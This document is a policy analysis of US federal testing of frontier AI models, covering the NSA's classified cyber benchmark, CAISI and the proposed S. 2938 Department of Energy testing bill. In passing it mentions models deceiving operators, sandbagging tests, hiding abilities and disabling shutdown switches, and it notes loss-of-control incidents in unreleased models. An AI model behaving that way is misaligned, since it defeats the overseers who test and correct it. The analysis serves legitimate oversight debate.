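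Trump also ruled out using Section 3 to require a licence or any other permission to release a model. A developer can therefore refuse to take part, or take part and ignore the findings. But the government has other ways to restrict a model.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's export control office told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its newest models. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says the office apparently acted on a tip from another company about a weakness in the models' restrictions. The classified benchmark did not exist yet. The suspension makes the testing scheme less voluntary than it sounds, because a company that declines to cooperate knows that officials can still use export controls. It may also make companies warier of CAISI, which belongs to the same department as the export control office.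 A developer that sends CAISI a model without safeguards gives it some of the best evidence for restricting that model.

Section 3 does not name the Department of Energy, though the department could be one of the "other agencies" with which the three leaders may coordinate. More importantly, the benchmark measures only cyber capability, so a model that gave excellent help with bomb design but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

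That is fairly unlikely for a general-purpose chatbot, since the strongest models tend to be good at many technical subjects, but much more likely for a specialised scientific model. Bearman recommended that the government also consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities when deciding which models to cover. Even if a model is covered because of its hacking ability, the public order does not require the NSA to pass it to NNSA during the 30 days.

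### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, The Next Web reported. On August 4 officials went through the framework with a group of companies, which agreed to it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that it was still unpublished.

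Some of the secrecy comes from the order, and some was the White House's choice.

| Part of the scheme | What outsiders could learn by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hacking benchmark | Nothing, because it is classified |
| Threshold for a covered model | Nothing, unless officials shared it with a developer or researcher "as appropriate" |
| Framework for companies | Only what the order and leaks revealed, although the framework is unclassified |
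| Trusted partners | Neither their names nor how to become one |
| Participating companies | No official list from the NSA |

Classifying the benchmark makes sense because a developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to fail them, and a foreign government could learn which kinds of attack worry the NSA most. The reasons for keeping the rules for taking part secret are less clear. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that their being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone." The companies may have insisted on confidentiality, but officials could have published a version without the commercial details.

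Companies that were not at the meeting are at a disadvantage because they may not know whether their models are likely to be covered, and small developers have fewer staff to handle a classified test. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) warned that the framework could become an industry standard without the protections that normally come with regulation. On August 3, five Democratic senators asked the administration for a public framework.

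The timing of access also seems to have changed a little. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials had encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. Testing a near-final version gives more accurate results, because a company may keep training a model until shortly before release, but it leaves less time to fix any problems the testers find.

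### Outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. For example, a benchmark made mostly of old software bugs might overrate a model whose training data described them. If the NSA had written the tasks and approved the scoring, it could easily miss this mistake.

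Trump's order gave the job of developing the benchmark to three agencies, so the NSA formally has less control than this criticism suggests. It is still likely to have the most influence over the technical details, because the other two agencies, CISA and the Treasury, may do little to limit it. The Brennan Center says that CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead this kind of work.

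The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres, a legal category that includes nearly all of the Department of Energy's laboratories. It suggests MITRE's national security centre, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The government already uses a similar process when it buys cloud services, which outside assessors examine before officials authorise them.

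The idea is practical because the four centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and Pentagon contracts, so the government would not have to build a new institution. The federation also argues that the centres have no stake in the result, because their agreements restrict outside work and so keep them from depending on AI developers for money.

The Department of Energy's experience gives some reason to doubt that last point. Its laboratories' legal status has not kept them separate from AI companies, because the department accepts the companies' help for the Genesis Mission and shares it with the laboratories. A rule against working for OpenAI does little to limit OpenAI's influence on a laboratory if the department that sponsors the laboratory wants OpenAI's computing credits.

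The sponsor is another problem. The Pentagon funds the four centres and the NSA is part of the Pentagon, so a MITRE analyst who found a serious flaw in the benchmark would be criticising her own centre's sponsor. She might well do it, and this outside check would be better than none. But she would be more independent if CAISI or Congress chose the assessors and received their reports.

The proposal would need some changes for nuclear tests. None of the four centres designs nuclear weapons, so their staff would struggle to tell whether NNSA had correctly judged an answer about a warhead. But with the right clearances, a statistician from the Institute for Defense Analyses could check how many people had graded each reply, how often they disagreed, whether the questions were new to the model, and whether the testers had removed its safeguards. Livermore could check the physics of a Los Alamos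 test while the outside centre checked the method.

### Whether to move the nuclear tests

If the nuclear tests moved to CAISI, the Energy Secretary would no longer oversee both the officials building Genesis and those in charge of judging its contributors' models. Companies would also have less to offer CAISI's managers, who are not trying to fill supercomputers or finish a weapons project.

CAISI has only $10 million a year for all its work. That is less than a quarter of the fee that the company running Livermore earned in 2025, and the fee doesn't include the laboratory's own costs. CAISI could hire a few nuclear experts, but it couldn't recreate the weapons laboratories' staff, secret test data and simulation codes, so it would have to borrow scientists from Los Alamos and Livermore. The same people might end up grading the models' answers as under the Energy Department, but a Commerce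 official would sign the report.

CAISI has also lost some of its independence. In June 2026 the administration told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while officials carried out Trump's new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing where possible. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) argues that open findings help companies and researchers, and that CAISI and the NSA should work together.

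The pause was only partial, since NIST (2026) released CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on July 17. By November, however, the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, also cited two former officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think closer contact with Trump could bring the centre more money and attention. It could also bring pressure to soften findings about companies helping the White House with Genesis.

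Even without that pressure, CAISI has a promotional job. Its current page lists among its duties guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards. A report that a leading American model could help somebody build a bomb would make both harder. This conflict is milder than when a laboratory's deadline depends on the model, but it resembles the old Atomic Energy Commission's because one body is supposed to both help an industry and examine its products.

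The NSA is a worse choice than the Department of Energy for testing what models know about nuclear weapons, because it lacks the weapons laboratories' expertise. It also has its own uses for AI that hacks well, since it breaks into foreign computers to collect intelligence as well as defending American ones. A model that can find unknown software flaws is useful to the agency even though it is dangerous in the hands of criminals.

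That creates a temptation during the 30 days of early access. An analyst could use a covered model to find a flaw in widely used software, then keep it secret for spying instead of telling the people who could fix it. The order lets developers negotiate limits on how the government uses their models, but the public can't read any limits that companies may have insisted on. The NSA can also ask for early access once it decides that a model is covered, which may bias it towards finding more hacking ability. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the agency was taking a key role in the testing programme.

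In a June 5 memorandum, three days after he signed the order, Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff "without delay." He also told the Pentagon, acting through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence to produce standard methods for testing national security AI. The NSA is therefore helping to write tests for a technology it has also been ordered to adopt quickly.

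The same memorandum partly fixed a problem that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had exposed. Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate his national security AI policies, but let agency heads grant exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements." If NNSA had to cut off a supplier again, it would have a clearer legal route to keep testing that company's models, though someone would still have to request the exception and report it to the White House.

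Since no other agency can do the nuclear grading, it would probably be better to divide the work than to move it. CAISI already gets models from five developers. Cleared CAISI staff could collect each model's answers to the same nuclear questions on a classified computer, remove the company names, mix the answers together and send them to the weapons laboratories to grade. A physicist at Los Alamos might still recognise a model's style, particularly if she used that model every day, but she would find it harder to grade OpenAI leniently if she couldn't be sure which answers were OpenAI's.

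## Bills that would make the department a mandatory evaluator

Federal agencies can test frontier models only with the cooperation of the companies that make them. On September 29, 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2938, a bill that would make testing by the Department of Energy compulsory for the largest models. Eight weeks later, President Trump gave the department the Genesis Mission, which would make it a much bigger builder of AI systems.

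### Which models the bill covers

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would apply to any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). For a language model, engineers estimate the total as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or about 1.02 × 10^26, so the bill would just cover it.

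AI chips like those in Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. If training ran at 40 percent of that speed, a company with 40,000 chips would reach the threshold in about ten weeks, while Venado, with 2,560, would take about three years. The bill would therefore cover the biggest commercial models but probably very few of the department's scientific ones.

The threshold measures how much computing went into a model, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. A small model for designing enzymes could be more worrying than a large chatbot and still fall far below 10^26. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Requiring that approval would make changes slow, but it would also stop a Secretary from quietly raising the threshold to spare a company that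 was helping with Genesis.

### What developers would have to do

Every covered developer would have to take part in the department's testing programme. On request, it would also have to hand over whatever the Secretary needed, which could include the model's code, training data, weights and design. Nobody could deploy a covered model without meeting these requirements. The penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

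The $1 million minimum fine is small for the largest companies. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $30 billion in April 2026, so the minimum would be a little over 1 percent of one day's revenue. The fine could be higher, but the senators did not specify who would set it or how.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described the bill as forcing developers to submit their models for testing before bringing them to market. However, the models would not have to pass, so a company that complied fully could release its model immediately after receiving an alarming report.

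The Secretary might still be able to delay a release. Hawley and Blumenthal did not define "participate", so the department could decide that a developer had not finished participating until the tests were over. They also set no deadline for completing a test, so a slow evaluation could hold up a product for months without any official having to defend a decision to block it. A Secretary could also help a Genesis contributor by testing its model first.

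The ban on deployment covers giving anyone outside the company access to a model, including by open-source release, but not the company's own use of it. That gap looks more serious than it did in 2025. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents involving unreleased models. The duty to participate would begin when a developer took steps to start a training run, so the department could ask for an unreleased model. However, it could not use the deployment ban to stop the company from running that model internally.

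### What the department would test

The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the programme, which would mainly run classified tests to estimate how likely each model was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, attempts by a model to deceive its operators, and serious harm to civil liberties, economic competition or labor markets.

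The word "nuclear" does not appear in the bill, although nuclear expertise is the main reason to assign testing to this department. Weaponisation would include nuclear weapons, along with many other things.

The definition of loss of control is so broad that testers would struggle to use it. It includes any case in which an AI system "behaves contrary to its instruction", which covers both a chatbot that writes four paragraphs when asked for three and an agent that disables its own shutdown switch. Nearly every model would have incidents to report, so the results would mean little unless the testers also graded their severity.

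The senators were more careful about test methods. They asked for red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and for tests at least as tough as real-world attempts to get around a model's safeguards. They also asked for blind evaluations, in which testers don't know whose model they are examining, and for independent assessments by third parties with access to classified material. But the department would have to arrange blind evaluations and third-party assessments only "to the extent feasible", and the Secretary would presumably decide what was feasible. Security clearances for outside experts take time, so a Secretary who didn't want them could plausibly call their assessments infeasible.

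Each developer would get a formal report on its model, but the department would not have to publish anything. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight of advanced AI, based on the test results. If the programme opened on time, that would leave nine months to test models and draw conclusions. The plan would recommend standards, licensing requirements and ways to monitor the use of AI hardware, and the Secretary would update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

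The senators' bill includes no budget for the testing. Congress could appropriate money later, but until it did, the testers would compete with Genesis for funds.

### Why the bill is unlikely to pass this year

The Senate sent S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee, which does not appear to have acted on it. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported in September that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote. The senators wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" and cited recent hacks of public websites by swarms of AI agents.

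House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections. Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX". The bill would have needed 60 votes in the Senate, where some of the senators best placed to help it had their own proposals. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on a rival bill by Amy Klobuchar, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune. It addressed biological and nuclear risks and was seen as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, released her own principles in October, including a role for federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

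S. 2938 will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would then have to reintroduce it. The next Congress may be more receptive. Senate Democrats are debating how to put guardrails on AI quickly once it begins, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). If Hawley and Blumenthal reintroduce the bill, they could fix several problems that the Genesis Mission has made worse.

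### The Secretary's conflict under the bill

Under S. 2938, Energy Secretary Chris Wright would be responsible for delivering Genesis, testing the models of companies that contribute to it, and recommending permanent rules for those companies. His department describes Genesis as a way to "secure technological leadership in the age of artificial intelligence" (Department of Energy). A test finding that slowed the leading American developers could make that goal harder to reach.

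The bill also does not specify where in the department the testers would work. The law that protects NNSA's staff from orders by the department's science officials would protect the testers only if Wright put the programme in NNSA. He could instead put it under Darío Gil, who runs Genesis. Congress has barred the Secretary from moving NNSA's existing functions elsewhere, but the new programme would not be one of them.

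The duty to hand over code and weights creates a different problem, because the department's laboratories are building their own AI models, some of them with companies. A scientist who studied OpenAI's training methods for the testing programme could later use what she learned on a Genesis project. Federal law already punishes officials who disclose trade secrets, but she could do this without disclosing anything. The bill neither restricts the department to using the material for testing nor requires a waiting period before testers return to building models.

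OpenAI might reasonably object to the laboratories examining its weights, even if it had nothing to hide, because its competitors belong to the same Genesis consortium as those laboratories.

Wright would also have a stake in the permanent plan. He would advise Congress on whether AI oversight needed a new agency, a new office in an existing one, or more money, and therefore on whether his own department should keep the job. The programme would also have to develop options for controlling artificial superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". If the government took over an AI company, the department would be an obvious place to put it, because it owns most of the national laboratories. That possibility is remote, but it would be odd for an evaluator to have any chance of acquiring the companies it evaluates.

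Compulsory testing would make the department more independent in one way, because a company could no longer respond to an unwelcome finding by withholding its next model from testing, though it could still withdraw its computing credits from Genesis.

### Whether the department would have to test its own models

A covered developer is a "person" who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an advanced AI system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Hawley and Blumenthal did not define "person". In federal law the word normally includes companies, but courts presume it excludes the government unless Congress indicates otherwise. The Supreme Court applied that presumption to the Postal Service in a 2019 patent case. The Department of Energy is therefore probably not a covered developer, even if its employees build large models.

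The contractors that run nearly all of the department's laboratories, by contrast, are generally companies or similar organisations, so they count as persons. A contractor that trained a model could be a covered developer even if the government owned the result, because designing or coding the system is enough. It is harder to determine whether the contractor built the model for commerce.

If Los Alamos trained a model above the threshold to design warhead parts and kept it on a classified network, the bill would probably not apply, because the laboratory would not be selling the model or offering it to anyone outside the government. If Argonne trained an equally large chemistry model and put the weights online for anyone to download, its contractor would have a hard time arguing that the model was not for use in interstate commerce. The bill's definition of deployment includes open-source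 releases, and companies across the country would use the model. The contractor might still argue that it was only carrying out the government's work. Hawley and Blumenthal borrowed their definition of commerce from the federal gun laws, which don't settle whether giving away software counts.

A company that built the model with a laboratory would probably be covered too. The Department of Energy's *RFI for Transformational AI Models* (2025) invited AI developers and other businesses to propose such partnerships to build models "with enhanced capabilities".

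Even if the bill covered a laboratory's contractor, the department would be enforcing the law against an organisation that it hires, pays and grades every year, and whose project it had approved. Hawley and Blumenthal could close much of this gap by adding federal agencies and their contractors to the definition, and by sending any department model above the threshold to testers at another agency. They would need a separate rule for small models in dangerous fields, because neither change would affect a model below 10^26 operations.

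### Earlier bills that joined building and testing

Before S. 2938, a group of senators listed the Department of Energy as one of four possible overseers of AI in their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*. The others were a new committee of existing agencies, the Commerce Department and a new agency. The senators cited the Department of Energy's supercomputers, laboratories and experience with classified information in its favour.

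As first drafted, the U.S. Senate's 2024 *Department of Energy AI Act* would have created a programme called FASST to build AI for science, energy and national security, with $2.4 billion a year for five years. FASST would also have included a programme for evaluating AI risks, explicitly combining the department's roles as builder and evaluator. A committee later replaced this text, as the marked-up version in the U.S. Congress' *Department of Energy AI Act* shows. The bill did not become law.

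The draft's list of risks suited the department better than the one in S. 2938. It began with whether AI could generate classified information or help produce nuclear weapons information, followed by chemical and biological threats, malware, deception and autonomous behaviour. The Secretary would have had to consult the Departments of Commerce, Defense and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, but participation by companies would have been voluntary.

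The draft placed risk evaluation inside a programme for building AI but guaranteed it no funding, so a Secretary could have met every spending requirement while giving the testers almost no money. The draft guaranteed at least $30 million a year to each of at least eight AI research centres, or at least $240 million in total. It reserved another 10 percent of the budget, also $240 million, for training and education.

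The draft would also have required the Secretary to develop "best-in-class AI foundation models". It defined a foundation model partly by its ability, or potential ability, to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Read literally, the draft would have required the department to build potentially dangerous models and then assess the danger through the same programme.

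The TEST AI Act instead paired the department with NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. A partner outside the department could question its methods and would notice if a finding disappeared. That protection is weaker now that NIST is contributing to the department's Genesis Mission. Shared responsibility also works badly if each partner assumes the other has checked the results. But a Commerce official would still have a reason to ask questions that someone who works for the Energy Secretary might avoid.

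### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, which appeared in November 2026, would give the department's laboratories a smaller role. It reads like a politician's policy paper, but it names no author and its origin is unclear.

Under this proposal, NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly write a scale of hazard levels for AI, along with the safeguards each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to their buildings and systems, and check the safeguards during development.

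The proposal takes its hazard scale partly from the way the Department of Energy classifies nuclear facilities. The department sorts them by whether an accident could cause harm beyond the site, across the site, or only around the building. It starts with the amount and type of radioactive material inside, which works because engineers can measure plutonium and calculate roughly where it would go. Nobody can measure the dangerous knowledge in a language model that way, and a new way of prompting it may reveal abilities that the first testers missed. An AI hazard level would have to change as testers learned more, and a company might dispute every increase.

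Still, this plan separates the roles better than S. 2938 does. The laboratories would help write the scale, but several other agencies would have to agree to it, and outsiders could read it. A dedicated federal team would conduct the examinations, but the plan does not specify which agency would employ that team. If the Department of Energy did, much of the advantage would disappear. The plan also concentrates on companies, so the department's own models might not be examined unless somebody applied the hazard scale to them as well.

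Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account of a company under federal supervision, divides the work more clearly. Ten to 12 resident examiners watch how the company behaves. A separate team from a national laboratory tests a version of each new model without safeguards before the company deploys the model, even internally. The testers have 30 days unless they justify an extension in writing. When they find a problem, the examiner in charge raises it with the company.

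A time limit like this would stop the Secretary from using S. 2938 to delay a rival's model indefinitely. A laboratory with a stake in the company would also have less influence, because its staff would supply findings without deciding what the company must do. But the fictional dispute never becomes public, so outsiders would still have to trust both teams.

A House discussion draft would make Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation the lead evaluator instead of the laboratories. According to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, ten times the centre's present budget, and let the centre pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. The centre would also license independent organisations to verify what developers do.

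### The case for the department

The best reason to choose the Department of Energy is that it could start soon. A new agency would first have to find offices, while the department already has classified computers, guarded buildings and staff with the clearances to use them. Its laboratories have more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the 2024 bill.

Compulsory testing would make the department's classified facilities more valuable, because the government would be collecting the weights of the country's most capable models, which foreign spies would want to steal. An agency that demanded the weights without being able to guard them could make the danger worse. Los Alamos already keeps a copy of an OpenAI model on a classified network, and the department's laboratories have protected nuclear weapon designs for decades, though not perfectly.

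The department could also use its own computers to test a model thoroughly, without asking the developer for computing time. Testing an AI agent may mean running it thousands of times on tasks that each take hours. A tester who depends on the developer's computers may have to stop early, and the developer may be able to see what is being tested.

The department also has nuclear expertise that no other civilian agency can match. Its scientists have long done dangerous work in which a small mistake can be fatal and someone has to decide beforehand which precautions are enough. That experience doesn't transfer automatically to software, but it is a better starting point than most agencies have.

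The department's laboratories study biology and cyber defence as well as nuclear weapons, and the 2024 drafters noted that the laboratories had used AI to forecast the spread of COVID-19. An agency that tested only for nuclear risks might miss a model that was moderately good at several kinds of harm.

### The case against the department

The most obvious objection is the conflict of interest. Like the old Atomic Energy Commission, the department would have compulsory powers over an industry it also wants to succeed. It would not grant licences, but it would recommend whether the government should introduce them.

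Secrecy would remain a problem even if the testers were completely independent. Classified testing is necessary when a model's answer might contain a weapons secret, but it makes much less sense for labor markets. If the department estimated that a model would put half the country's paralegals out of work, university economists should be able to examine the assumptions behind the estimate, and the affected workers might want to see them too. The bill calls for classified testing across its whole list of incidents, whether or not the subject requires it.

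The department could keep the exact questions secret, as Scale AI does with its chemistry test, but publish the methods, the number of testers and the overall scores. As written, S. 2938 would extend the secrecy of Executive Order 14409's cyber benchmarks to nearly every danger from AI.

The department also has much less experience with some of these dangers than with nuclear weapons. Judging whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test takes different skills from judging whether a bomb design would work. Many of the people who have those skills work at AI companies, universities and nonprofits, and some would not want a job that required a clearance and stopped them from publishing. Measuring damage to economic competition would require other experts, whom a weapons laboratory has had little reason to hire.

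A narrower bill would fit the department better. Celeste Maloy's ATOMIC Act, the House bill that KSL covered, focuses on AI and nuclear risk. Limiting the compulsory tests to nuclear and radiological weapons would keep them on the subject where the department is hardest to replace. It would also leave other agencies free to publish their work on labor markets, and the department would not need to build expertise in economics.
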